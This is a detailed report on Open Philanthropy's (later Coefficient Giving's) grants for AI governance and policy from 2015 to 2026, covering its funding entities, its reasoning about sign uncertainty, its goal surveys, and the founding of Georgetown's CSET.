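# Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance and policy, 2015 to 2026

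## The funder, its legal entities and the kinds of grant it makes

Open Philanthropy is an American organization that studies where charitable money might do the most good and recommends grants, chiefly from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its causes include malaria, lead poisoning, farm animal welfare, housing and, since 2015, the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, and its president, Emily Oehlsen, recall that few philanthropists worked on AI risk when it began. Some of its AI money goes to scientists who try to make the systems themselves safe, and some goes to people, mostly in think tanks and universities, who work out or argue for what governments and companies should do about AI.

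### Whose money it is and who decides

Tuna has run the couple's giving since 2011, using money Moskovitz made. According to a late 2025 profile in Forbes India, his personal fortune was $11 billion, with roughly another $10 billion already in Good Ventures, the couple's private foundation, and more in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which a donor proposes grants. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS, the university's center on philanthropy. Good Ventures has no staff and relies on Open Philanthropy's employees to find and evaluate recipients. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, written before the renaming, listed Tuna and Moskovitz as the source of most of its grant money and most of its operating budget. Many public entries say "Open Philanthropy recommended a grant" because another body usually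 paid it.

Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* sets out which bodies pay and which only employ people.

| Entity | Legal form | Part in a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | Private foundation | Pays most grants |
| Coefficient Giving Action Fund (formerly Open Philanthropy Action Fund) | 501(c)(4) social welfare organization | Pays grants, and may fund lobbying |
| Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc | 501(c)(3) public charity | Pays grants, including those of some pooled funds |
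| Donor-advised funds | Accounts at public charities | Pay grants that the donor proposes |
| Coefficient Giving LLC | Limited liability company | Employs the staff who investigate and recommend grants |
| Coefficient Giving Research | Nonprofit research organization | Employs most of the researchers |

The difference between the first two rows matters most for policy work because US tax law penalizes a private foundation for spending on lobbying (attempts to influence specific legislation), while a 501(c)(4) organization may lobby without a set limit.

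The donors keep a firm hold at board level, where Tuna and Moskovitz fill two of the four seats at both the LLC and the research organization. Tuna chairs both boards, and Berger also sits on both. The donors are less involved in individual grants. Forbes India reports that Tuna does not usually talk to grantees, though she and Berger hold a weekly walking meeting on strategy and how fast to spend. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from the second half of 2026, explains that a typical grant in these fields now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Two employees can therefore largely decide a grant, so it matters a good deal who they are.

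Luke Muehlhauser has been the leading figure in the funder's AI governance work. According to his staff page at Coefficient Giving, he joined in 2015 as a research analyst after running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. As head of the AI governance and policy team, he covered both American and international policy until July 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney would take over American AI policy, along with government relations and a fund for economic growth. Muehlhauser helped recruit him and renamed his own team "AI Governance & International Policy", though it may still make some American grants while Watney hires. Watney came from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that he co-founded in 2022 and that Open Philanthropy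 supported from its early days, and he now oversees grants to similar organizations.

Other donors also follow the organization's advice. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts their share at over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that the organization directed in 2025, across all causes. Most of the outside money that it has publicized went to causes other than AI. For example, Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and Lucy Southworth, the wife of Google co-founder Larry Page, helped to start pooled funds on lead poisoning and economic growth. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced that, with the change of name, every program area became a fund that outsiders can pay into, and that large donors can also choose single grants from a menu that the staff draw up for them. Berger told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that this advice is "a little bit more opinionated" than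 what other consultants offer. The AI program is now the Navigating Transformative AI fund. A copy of its call for governance proposals on Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, mentions contributions from Good Ventures and more than 20 philanthropists but gives no amounts.

The couple's foundation gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in the $124 million round that Anthropic, another AI developer, raised in 2021. According to Forbes India, neither the couple nor the foundation owns any part of OpenAI. The Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025, was moved into a nonprofit vehicle early that year. Tuna said the purpose was to return any large gain to philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple no longer stand to profit privately from the stake, but the size of the charitable pool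 still depends on Anthropic's fortunes, while their grants pay for policy work that could constrain the company.

### What the funder means by AI governance

In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser gave a working definition of AI governance as the local and global norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions ("not just governments") that will influence how the development and use of AI affect society. Under this definition, a company's internal rule about testing a model before release counts as governance just as much as a statute does.

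Within that area, the funder supports only work that may improve the outcome of *transformative AI*, which Muehlhauser defined as software that affects the world's path at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition depends on the size of the effect, not on how the software works or how capable it is. He did not assume artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-like range. As an example of a worst case without it, which he hoped was very unlikely, he described narrow systems of limited ability automating parts of nuclear command and control in the United States and Russia and becoming the main cause of an accidental large-scale nuclear war. The definition can therefore include modest technology used in a dangerous place, but it excludes most of what people meant in 2020 by a "fourth industrial revolution".

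Muehlhauser distinguished two activities within AI governance. *Governance research* improves the general understanding of how to govern AI well, and his examples included grants to GovAI, an AI governance research group. *Governance practice and influence* makes it more likely that companies, governments and others put good ideas into effect. His examples included training and advice for governments by the Wilson Center, a Washington policy forum that ran AI seminars for congressional staff, and by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). This kind of influence is much broader than lobbying in the legal sense, since a seminar that explains machine learning to a senator's aide need not discuss any bill.

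Muehlhauser did not require grantees to share his concern with transformative AI. He wrote that few people working on AI governance did, because the subject is speculative and lies beyond most institutions' planning horizon. He asked whether the work had a decent chance of eventually helping, whatever the grantee's motive. Such judgments depend heavily on the grantmaker's private theory of how, for example, a study of the semiconductor supply chain leads to a better outcome decades later. In 2020 he admitted that he had no concrete list of policy goals he was confident in.

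Berger and Oehlsen's later essay gives a fuller list of policy work they value, only some of which the organization has funded. The list includes "if-then" safety policies, under which an AI company commits to a given protection if its model shows a given dangerous ability. It also includes academic centers and think tanks, proposals to require safety practices of large developers, such as California's bill SB 53, and research on international institutions. They say they are typically skeptical of regulation that would do little about the worst risks.

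### Recipients and grants

The largest policy recipients tend to be think tanks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which works on AI standards, international governance, and governing AI through its chips and data centers, received a two-year grant of $11,510,081 in 2025, according to a copy of the grant entry in an outside database, Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. Grants to university centers range from the $55 million that founded CSET to the $35,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for research activities at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, routed through a separate nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Fellowship programs fund people at the start of their careers. Pivotal Research received £686,000 (about $866,000) for fellowships that guide students through research on global catastrophic risks. Advocacy groups press for particular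 measures. Open Philanthropy gave Good Ancestors two grants totaling $580,236 for its campaign in Australia for policies against catastrophic risks.

Open Philanthropy makes both general support and project grants. A recipient may spend a *general support* grant on anything within its mission. The Center for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that promotes AI issues, develops policy and runs educational programs, received $3 million over two years in general support. A *project grant* pays for a stated piece of work, often led by a named person. The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change received $636,000 over two years for papers, roundtables and policy briefings led by Jakob Mökander. The University of Oxford received $264,666 for a project on protecting advanced AI systems from cyber theft, led by Brianna Rosen and Ciaran Martin at its Blavatnik School of Government.

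A *gift at a leader's discretion* relies on the judgment of one person inside a large institution. Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, a research organization that has long worked for the US government, $6 million to spend as its president, Jason Matheny, saw fit. Matheny allocated it to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. An *exit grant* ends a relationship and gives the recipient time to find other funders. The Center for AI Safety, which combines research and field-building with advocacy on existential risk from AI, received an exit grant of $1,866,559, enough for about a year of operations. Open Philanthropy also made what it called "experimental grants" to learn about new approaches, and vetted them less than usual.

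### What the public record shows and omits

Anyone can look up most of these grants. Coefficient Giving says in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* that each fund's database includes the "vast majority" of the fund's grants, usually added within a few months. It says it rarely leaves a grant out, and does so when publicity might endanger the grantee or make its work much less effective, especially in a sensitive political or legal setting. Its privacy notice refers only to publishing "many grants". Such exceptions seem more likely in policy advocacy than in, say, malaria prevention, so the public record may be less complete for these grants than for the organization's grants as a whole.

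Open Philanthropy has explained some of its listed grants much more fully than others. Its 2019 page about CSET argued at length for the grant and listed its reservations, but later policy grants of several million dollars got a few sentences. The entry for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's $11.5 million gives only the sum, a one-line description of the institute, and a note that the grant follows earlier support. The entry for the RAND gift identifies Trevor Levin, of the governance team, as the person who recommended it, but gives no reasons. These entries also don't record what the funder expected a grant to achieve, or whether it did. The older pages are limited as evidence too. Wilson Center staff reviewed the page on a $291,214 grant to pilot an AI policy training program, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center*, before it was published, which does little to encourage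 frank criticism. Since mid-2025 the organization has stopped producing summary pages for most grants, so a new entry may be little more than a line in a table.

Open Philanthropy's grants database had fields for a grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date, but none for the entity that paid. Some of the grants in it certainly came from a 501(c)(4) organization. A 2018 entry, outside AI, covers a monetary policy campaign by the Center for Popular Democracy's lobbying arm. Longterm Wiki's *Center for Popular Democracy Action Fund* preserves the statement that a 501(c)(4) social welfare organization made the grant and that the recipient expected to spend it mainly on lobbying, but the entry did not name the paying organization. The short AI entries on Good Ancestors and the Center for Responsible Innovation include no such statement, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether the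 Open Philanthropy Action Fund, Good Ventures or someone else supplied the money. The database therefore cannot show how much the Open Philanthropy Action Fund has spent on AI policy.

The promise to publish covers grants that a fund has made. This should include grants from other donors' pooled contributions, although the entries do not identify the contributors. Grants that a donor makes personally from a custom menu seem to fall outside the promise.

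All this makes the scale of governance grantmaking hard to establish. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone, though in March Berger's annual letter had warned that AI giving might not grow dramatically that year. None of these totals gives a separate figure for governance. Berger's letter puts technical safety research at $157 million in 2025, which leaves $194 million of that year's total for everything else, if both figures use the same categories. Some unknown part of that remainder may be policy work. The organization's description of the total does not mention governance, but the same post cites a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and Muehlhauser and his colleague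 Catherine Brewer recommended that grant. Adding up the grants in the database would not produce a governance total either, because technical and policy grants share one fund, and a general support grant to a body like the Center for AI Safety pays for both kinds of work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an outside survey of funders, relies on the public entries of two Coefficient Giving funds and acknowledges that its compiler does not know the value of the unpublished grants.

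## Why research came before advocacy, 2015 to 2020

When Open Philanthropy took up AI risk in 2015, its staff did not think anyone yet knew which policies to push for. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, their short investigation of the field that year, found very few people working on the problem. The staff used such investigations to decide which causes deserved closer study. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each ran on about $1 million a year, and three newer groups had no budget figures to report. Elon Musk had just given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, to pass on to researchers, and about 300 applicants had asked for a total of nearly $100 million.

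Open Philanthropy's staff judged that the risks and the policy options were both "poorly understood" and that arguing for regulation would be premature. They also asked whether funding work on the subject might itself lead to bad regulation. They guessed that it would more likely help prevent it, because careful thought about policy should make needless rules less likely. Governments might eventually regulate AI whatever funders did, and the staff reasoned that more study should then make the rules better. They thought technical research was especially unlikely to provoke regulation, because lawmakers would see less need to step in if computer scientists were visibly taking the risks seriously.

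In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. But he thought the AI systems of 2016 posed few risks and did much good, and he feared that regulation would slow them down or drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that people paid with Open Philanthropy's money to think about the misuse of AI would seek as much attention for the subject as they could get, which might bring on the regulation he wanted to avoid. Alarming press coverage could also turn AI researchers against any discussion of risk.

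He still wanted to fund policy analysis. He thought exaggerated press coverage had already made premature regulation a real risk, so staying out of the subject would not prevent it. He hoped to support institutions that would say credibly whether and when governments should step in, even if their answer for the foreseeable future was "not yet". Where he could, he preferred work that would be useful in many futures, above all increasing the number of people who understood the problem.

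The first AI grant, in 2015, reflected this caution. Open Philanthropy helped fund the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, which invited work on verifying software, legal liability for autonomous systems, and which AI policies were worth studying. A panel of experts chose the winners, and Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had chosen them.

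### The Nunn-Lugar Act as a model

By December 2020, when Muehlhauser published his account of the governance grants, the concern went beyond regulation coming too early. He also doubted whether many policy goals would do good even if achieved at the right time. His account began, however, with a case in which philanthropy had helped a policy succeed.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over 600 metric tons of fissile material, and more than a million of its citizens worked at nuclear facilities. Dick Cheney, then US defense secretary, estimated that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their arsenal, as many as 250 weapons could escape their control. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the problem, and Ash Carter and others wrote its report. Shortly before the report came out, Carnegie's president arranged for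 them to brief Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Nunn later recalled that the report had an "astounding effect" and that he and Lugar built a consensus among senators within three or four weeks.

The resulting Nunn-Lugar Act, which Carter helped draft, provided hundreds of millions of dollars and scientific expertise to help former Soviet states dismantle weapons and secure what remained. By 2013 the program had eliminated 7,616 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

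It is less clear how much credit the foundations deserve for this. In a footnote, Muehlhauser quotes a book in which Carter and William Perry write that Nunn, Lugar and their aides were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. The bill might have come about without the report, perhaps later or in a weaker form. Muehlhauser uses the example only to show that technology policy can reduce a catastrophic risk on a large scale, and he says explicitly that he is not likening AI to loose warheads or calling for arms control.

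Hardly anyone could think it bad for the world to lock up stray warheads, so the task force only had to find a workable method and persuade Congress to pay for it. Muehlhauser thought AI, by contrast, offered very few goals as plainly good.

### Goals that might do harm if achieved

Muehlhauser called such policy changes *intermediate goals*, meaning goals a funder pursues because they should improve the eventual outcome of transformative AI. He gave two examples of goals whose effect he could not confidently call good or bad.

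One policy with uncertain effects was tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe. It might reduce catastrophic risk by making developers more careful. It might also raise the risk by shifting the lead to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Which effect would be larger depends on how easily AI development can move, how far behind the less careful countries are, and whether they would copy the rules.

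The other was faster AI development everywhere. Quicker economic growth might make politics less of a fight over fixed shares, but faster development would leave less time to find and test the technical and political measures that transformative AI will need. *Differential technological development*, an earlier look at the same question, raised another consideration in favor of speed, that very advanced AI could help overcome other global catastrophic risks if the world first survived the risks of AI. Rules that slow companies in the United States and Europe change the overall pace of development as well as who leads it, so it is hard to have a firm view on regulation without a view on speed.

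Muehlhauser used the term *sign uncertainty* for not knowing whether success would help or harm. This differs from doubt about whether a campaign can succeed, and it lowers a grant's expected value more, as he showed with an invented example in a footnote. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose another $1 million grant has the same 40% chance of producing 100 units, a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and a 40% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or one unit for every $50,000.

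The second grant is no less likely to succeed than the first and is twice as likely to help as to harm, but each unit of expected benefit costs twice as much. In this example, a unit costs $10,000 divided by the difference between the chance of benefit and the chance of harm, so the cost rises quickly as the two chances get closer. The last two rows of the table extend his figures.

| Chance of +100 units | Chance of no effect | Chance of −100 units | Expected units | Cost per unit |
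|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 40 | $25,000 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 | $50,000 |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 10 | $100,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 | No benefit at any price |

Muehlhauser stressed that this is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning with no extra penalty for doing harm. Open Philanthropy practiced "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. As the arithmetic shows, this approach can tolerate projects that come to nothing much better than projects that may backfire. The organization also wanted each grant to meet a minimum benefit per dollar, but had not yet settled on a minimum for work of this kind. At one unit of benefit per $30,000, for example, the grant with no downside would have passed and the one that might do harm would have failed. Muehlhauser had met this problem more often in AI governance than in some other areas, including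 grants for technical research on AI alignment, which aims to make systems do what their designers intend.

The example is only as reliable as its probabilities, and nobody can measure the chance that European regulation makes the world less safe. But the arithmetic shows that a funder can think a goal is probably good and still be right to spend the money elsewhere.

### What he funded instead

Muehlhauser described four kinds of work that the governance grants tended to support:

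- Research, like GovAI's, on how AI may develop, which abilities could make it transformative, and which intermediate goals would help.
- Research and advocacy for the goals that Open Philanthropy had come to think were good. His examples were work by Andrew Lohn and by Michèle Flournoy and colleagues, both from 2020, on how hard it is to gain high assurance in advanced AI systems, meaning strong grounds for confidence that they will behave as intended.
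- Building up the field by finding and supporting capable people, through scholarships, advice on AI policy careers, and institutions such as GovAI.
- Training and advice like that of CSET and the Wilson Center, especially on subjects such as technology competition between great powers.

Despite the preference for research, Muehlhauser was willing to fund advocacy for a goal once he was fairly sure that achieving it would help. In 2020, assurance was the only goal he named as meeting that standard. This makes sense, because an official who learns that nobody can yet verify a complex AI system has reason to be careful with it, whether AI development is fast or slow and whichever country leads.

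His post also lists 37 grants made since 2015 at least partly for their effect on AI governance, with his rough guess at the share of each that went to governance. He put that share above 90% for 22 of them, 14 of which date from 2020. The number of grants is a poor guide to spending, since 2019 has only two entries but one is the large grant to CSET. Most of the recipients are universities, think tanks or named scholars. He explained that annual spending varied widely with staff time and available opportunities.

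Berger and Oehlsen later gave much the same explanation for the early choices. Because of the uncertainty, they wrote, Open Philanthropy funded academic research, new institutions and training, and left grantees free to follow approaches they thought promising. Many grantees disagreed with each other about the risks and the remedies, which Berger and Oehlsen considered an advantage.

### Attempts to settle the goals

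In July 2021 Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2021), reported that research had done little to settle which goals were good. The post, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, was a more candid one for readers who shared his *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future deserve great weight in decisions today. He said he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, and they agreed on very little. They disagreed even about whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk, and there might be less consensus than a few years earlier. He added that there were too few longtermists to hire for the work, and that it was hard to design a project that would settle such questions if the researchers were not longtermists.

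One reader, who posted as weeatquince and had helped governments with long-term decisions, doubted that people had seriously tried to find good goals. He had seen almost none of the usual tools of long-range planning, such as listing candidate goals, working through scenarios and running tabletop exercises. He said he had not found it difficult to come up with good goals himself. One of his was to equip people with influence over AI to make good decisions when the time came, which led him to concrete measures such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI.

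Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of such work in private, and that it had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already lean toward its conclusions. There was no consensus even on the goal of making governments generally smarter about AI. Some thought it would do harm, and others thought it would not matter much.

That reply is a partial concession. Outsiders could neither check nor improve on arguments that stayed private, and a failure to persuade a small circle does not show that the questions have no answer. Muehlhauser's standard was also demanding. Equipping officials to make good decisions sounds safe to most people, but he wanted goals that were both good and likely to matter.

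Open Philanthropy then commissioned the kind of systematic survey that weeatquince had found missing. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, published it in March 2023 as *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. It had invited 229 people whom it believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied in October and November 2022. Rethink Priorities asked them how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, what overall plan they would propose for humanity to manage transformative AI, when they expected transformative AI, and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was. It defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention, and gave better malaria vaccines and higher literacy in sub-Saharan Africa as comparisons from global health.

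The public announcement includes none of the ratings, so it does not show which of the 53 goals had wide support, or whether any did. MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), who posted it, at first shared the summary of results only with readers who asked for access. In July 2023 MichaelA opened it to anyone with the link but kept rules on how readers could share the contents. In a LessWrong comment under the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, a commenter who was evidently one of the survey's organizers also warned that the answers came before ChatGPT and the openings for policy that followed, so some omissions would look odd. Because Rethink Priorities chose respondents for their knowledge of longtermist AI governance, even a firm majority would have shown only what that community believed.

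A GovAI survey at about the same time found much more agreement, on a narrower question. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether companies trying to build human-level AI should adopt each of 50 practices. Among the 51 who replied, each practice except one had majority support. Nearly all supported testing models for dangerous abilities, assessing risks before release and bringing in outside auditors.

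There is less doubt about whether these practices help or harm than about whether a law does, because a company that tests its model before release does not obviously let a more reckless rival take the lead. The result suggests that at least some goals for companies were clear enough by 2023. It does not help with Muehlhauser's two examples, regulation in the United States and Europe and the pace of AI development. *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance* describes 15 distinct outlooks, each with its own assumptions and recommendations, without trying to settle the disagreement among them.

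### Whether research is any safer

Research can also do harm. Karnofsky worried in 2016 about analysts who profit from attention, and Muehlhauser conceded in a footnote that even the governance work he most admired typically carried "some remaining sign uncertainty", meaning it might do more harm than good. Daniel Dewey described what he called strategic risks in *Potential risks from advanced AI*. These risks come from how powerful actors respond to the prospect of transformative AI. A well-researched briefing on great-power competition could add to them if officials conclude from it that they must win a race. Rethink Priorities' organizers evidently saw some danger even in publishing a survey of opinions, since MichaelA attributed the change in access partly to a shift in his sense of the risks and benefits.

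A better argument for research is that it usually leaves more room for correction. A campaign for a law commits its backers to one answer, while a funder can pay for several studies that contradict each other. Berger and Oehlsen give an example from later years. One group that Open Philanthropy had funded found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens, while RAND, which it also funded, found that the models available at the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. The two papers examined somewhat different conditions, so reading both is more informative than reading only one.

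Building up the field is harder to defend this way. People trained with these grants would eventually advocate something, and nobody could know in 2018 what. Open Philanthropy was in effect betting that a larger, better-informed group would later choose better goals than it could at the time. That seems a reasonable bet, but it only postpones the uncertainty about whether advocacy would help or harm.

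Open Philanthropy's 2015 reasoning also gave it grounds for some advocacy. If governments were going to regulate AI anyway, and more attention would make the rules better, then careful advocacy for a well-designed rule might have helped too. The reasoning justifies putting research first only if the funder could not yet tell a well-designed rule from a bad one. That was probably true in 2015, but it became a weaker excuse each year that the funder kept studying the question.

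### What waiting costs

Muehlhauser never estimated how much it is worth spending to find out whether a goal is good, but his example can be used to do so. If a study could show in advance, without error, whether the grant with a 20% chance of doing harm would be harmful, the funder would refuse the grant in those cases. On average it would then spend $800,000 on the project and gain 40 units. If the study cost $200,000, the total would be $1 million for 40 units, the same return as the grant with no downside.

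Delay can cancel that gain. If the study takes so long that the project's chance of success falls from 40% to 20%, the same $1 million buys 20 units, no better than funding the project without a study. With these figures, waiting is better only if the delay cuts the chance of success by less than half and the study's answer is correct.

Nobody can reliably quantify either condition, but the evidence from the years after 2020 counts against waiting. Private research had not produced agreement on the goals by 2021, and the policy openings that followed ChatGPT came within two years of Muehlhauser's post. Berger and Oehlsen add that AI's growing economic importance has created a "well-financed opposition" to many AI safety efforts. Some measures would probably have met less resistance in, say, 2019, although far fewer legislators would have been interested in them.

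In 2015 the staff had worried about the opposite mistake, starting too early. They thought the largest risks were probably decades away, so early work might prove redundant once other people took up the problem. They went ahead because a mature research effort takes years to build and because surveyed experts gave some chance of very capable AI within 10 years. In a 2021 post, Muehlhauser made a similar case for patience. He expected many of the most important decisions to fall in an "AI crunch time" lasting perhaps 2 to 15 years. If it came this century, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. Until then he advised people to build credibility and experience so that they could act when the choices became clearer. If he was right about the dates, it was important to have trained people and trusted institutions in place by the mid-2020s, and research grants were a sensible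 way to get them. The grants would have been in time for the early end of his range, but with only a few years to spare.

The Nunn-Lugar case supports this defense up to a point. Carter's report was ready when senators turned their attention to Soviet weapons, and money spent after that would have come too late. But Carter also briefed the senators and stayed to help write the bill, which a grantee who only published a report would not have done.

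Muehlhauser noted in 2021 that Open Philanthropy could spend heavily on a goal without expert consensus if its own thinking was clear enough. In 2023 he published a list of twelve policy ideas.

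## The founding of CSET in 2019 and what followed

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended its largest grant for preparing officials to make choices that nobody could yet specify. Georgetown University would receive $55 million over five years to found CSET, a think tank on technology and national security. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the grant on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. According to The Hoya (2019), Georgetown's student newspaper, Open Philanthropy had never made a larger grant, and its only earlier one to the university was $250,000 for research on marijuana legalization. The CSET grant came to $11 million a year, about ten times the Future of Humanity Institute's annual budget when Open Philanthropy first surveyed the field in 2015.

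### The gap, the university and the director

Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning on the grant's public page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The staff, whose investigator for the grant was Muehlhauser, expected calls for government action to become more frequent if AI research kept moving quickly. A large funding decision or a new regulation might then do great good or harm, depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. The staff did not know what officials should decide, but they could pay for advisers who would understand the technology when the decisions came. The plan assumed that officials who know more about AI make better choices, an assumption that some veterans of the field still doubted in 2021.

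Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, told Georgetown University that demand for policy analysis on AI had grown "much faster than the supply", and that technologists and policymakers each tended to miss the details of the other's work. Mark Giordano, who ran Georgetown's program in science, technology and international affairs, told The Hoya that industry demand made it very hard for universities to hire faculty in AI and cybersecurity.

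Georgetown won the center over several other highly ranked universities. Joel Hellman, dean of its School of Foreign Service, thought the main attraction was the school's ties to the defense, intelligence, legislative and regulatory communities in Washington and its networks in Asia and Europe. Matheny also mentioned the many alumni who work in policy. As a university in Washington, Georgetown had students who wanted government careers, which suited a center that planned to train future officials as well as advise current ones.

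The staff devoted much of the page to their case for Matheny. He had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence agencies' research organization, from 2015 to 2018. He was a member of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018, and he had co-chaired the task force behind the White House's 2016 plan for AI research. He had also worked for years in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research on growing animal products from cells. The staff took this as a sign that he shared their interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. They spoke to several leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking, who described him as respected and well informed. These were reference checks on background, so the leaders are not named on the page.

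Most of the founding team came from government or national security work.

| Person | First role at CSET | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey Murdick | Director of data science | Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Department of Homeland Security, IARPA |
| William Hannas | Lead analyst | CIA analyst of Chinese science and technology |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy and plans | Open Philanthropy; then research on Chinese AI in Beijing |
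| Tessa Baker | Director of operations | Consultant to government executives |
| Ben Buchanan | Faculty fellow | Georgetown scholar of cybersecurity and statecraft |
| Jamie Baker | Distinguished fellow | Chief judge, US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces |
| Michael Sulmeyer | Senior fellow | Cyber and arms control policy at the Pentagon |

Toner had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, so the funder knew very well at least one of the people it was backing. The page lists that job in her biography.

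CSET had three stated goals. It would assess developments in important technologies around the world, especially in countries that concern US policymakers. It would write reports and briefings that gave policy audiences practical options, and it would prepare staff, students and faculty for important policy jobs.

### Why superiority is not the same as security

Open Philanthropy's staff also agreed with Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, that people in national security focused too much on technological superiority. Danzig had made the argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about it.

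Danzig accepted that the US military had strong reasons to want better technology than any adversary. Technological superiority is commonly justified as a deterrent, but deterrence only affects someone who is deciding whether to attack. It doesn't prevent a malfunction or a chain of events that nobody intended. He also thought that other countries almost always acquire a new technology soon after the country that invented it. Their safety standards are likely to be lower and less well funded, and each new user adds to the number of complex systems that can interact in unexpected ways. Danzig therefore expected the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk of losing control of the technology.

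He thought nobody could reliably estimate that risk, and he had little faith in the usual remedy of keeping a human "in the loop" of an automated operation. He wanted the Pentagon to plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, and to design systems that fail less harmfully and recover more easily. He also wanted the United States to help its opponents control their systems, through shared reporting, joint contingency plans, norms and treaties.

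Open Philanthropy's staff applied this to advanced AI, where they thought some of the most important risks were accidents or *emergent effects*, Danzig's term for properties that appear in a whole system but in none of its parts. His example was the First World War, which he saw as a consequence of how countries had adapted to new technology. The staff had in mind arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. They believed that officials who pursued superiority single-mindedly could make such risks much worse.

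The argument depends on how quickly a technology spreads. If the leading country could keep its rivals many years behind, fewer careless militaries would have the dangerous systems during those years, and superiority might reduce accidents. Export controls on AI chips, which CSET alumni later helped put in place, are an attempt to slow the spread. Someone who accepts Danzig's warning could support them for that reason, or oppose them because they make cooperation with China harder.

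### The four reservations

The staff listed four reservations on the grant page, and the years since give some evidence on each.

They worried that useful advice might not yet be possible, because the benefits and risks of advanced AI were "speculative and poorly understood". In semiconductor policy, starting early was an advantage. Saif Khan, who researched chips at CSET and later worked on export controls in government, said in ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* that CSET then had "all the time in the world" to prepare ideas for when officials wanted them. CSET (2026) recalled in its annual report that it published a paper on the importance of AI chips a year before the pandemic made chip shortages front-page news. Khan attributes the advantage to supply chains being physical and fairly predictable, so an analyst who learns the details can work out what a new policy would do.

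There are fewer such facts about advanced AI, the subject the staff had worried about. In the summer of 2025, more than six years after the founding grant, CSET held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research. The workshop's report recorded where the experts agreed and disagreed, and what data might settle their disagreements. That helps officials see what is in dispute, but the staff's doubt about how much useful advice anyone can give on advanced AI still partly applies.

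The staff also feared that CSET would bring on premature regulation by drawing attention to AI, but they trusted it to communicate carefully. CSET says in its *Funding Policy* that it does not lobby or advocate for policies, although its publications may include researchers' judgments about which actions would promote security. Its analysts sometimes go further in the press. In 2025 three of them argued in The Hill that barring states from regulating AI, as Congress was considering, would stifle innovation and even endanger national security.

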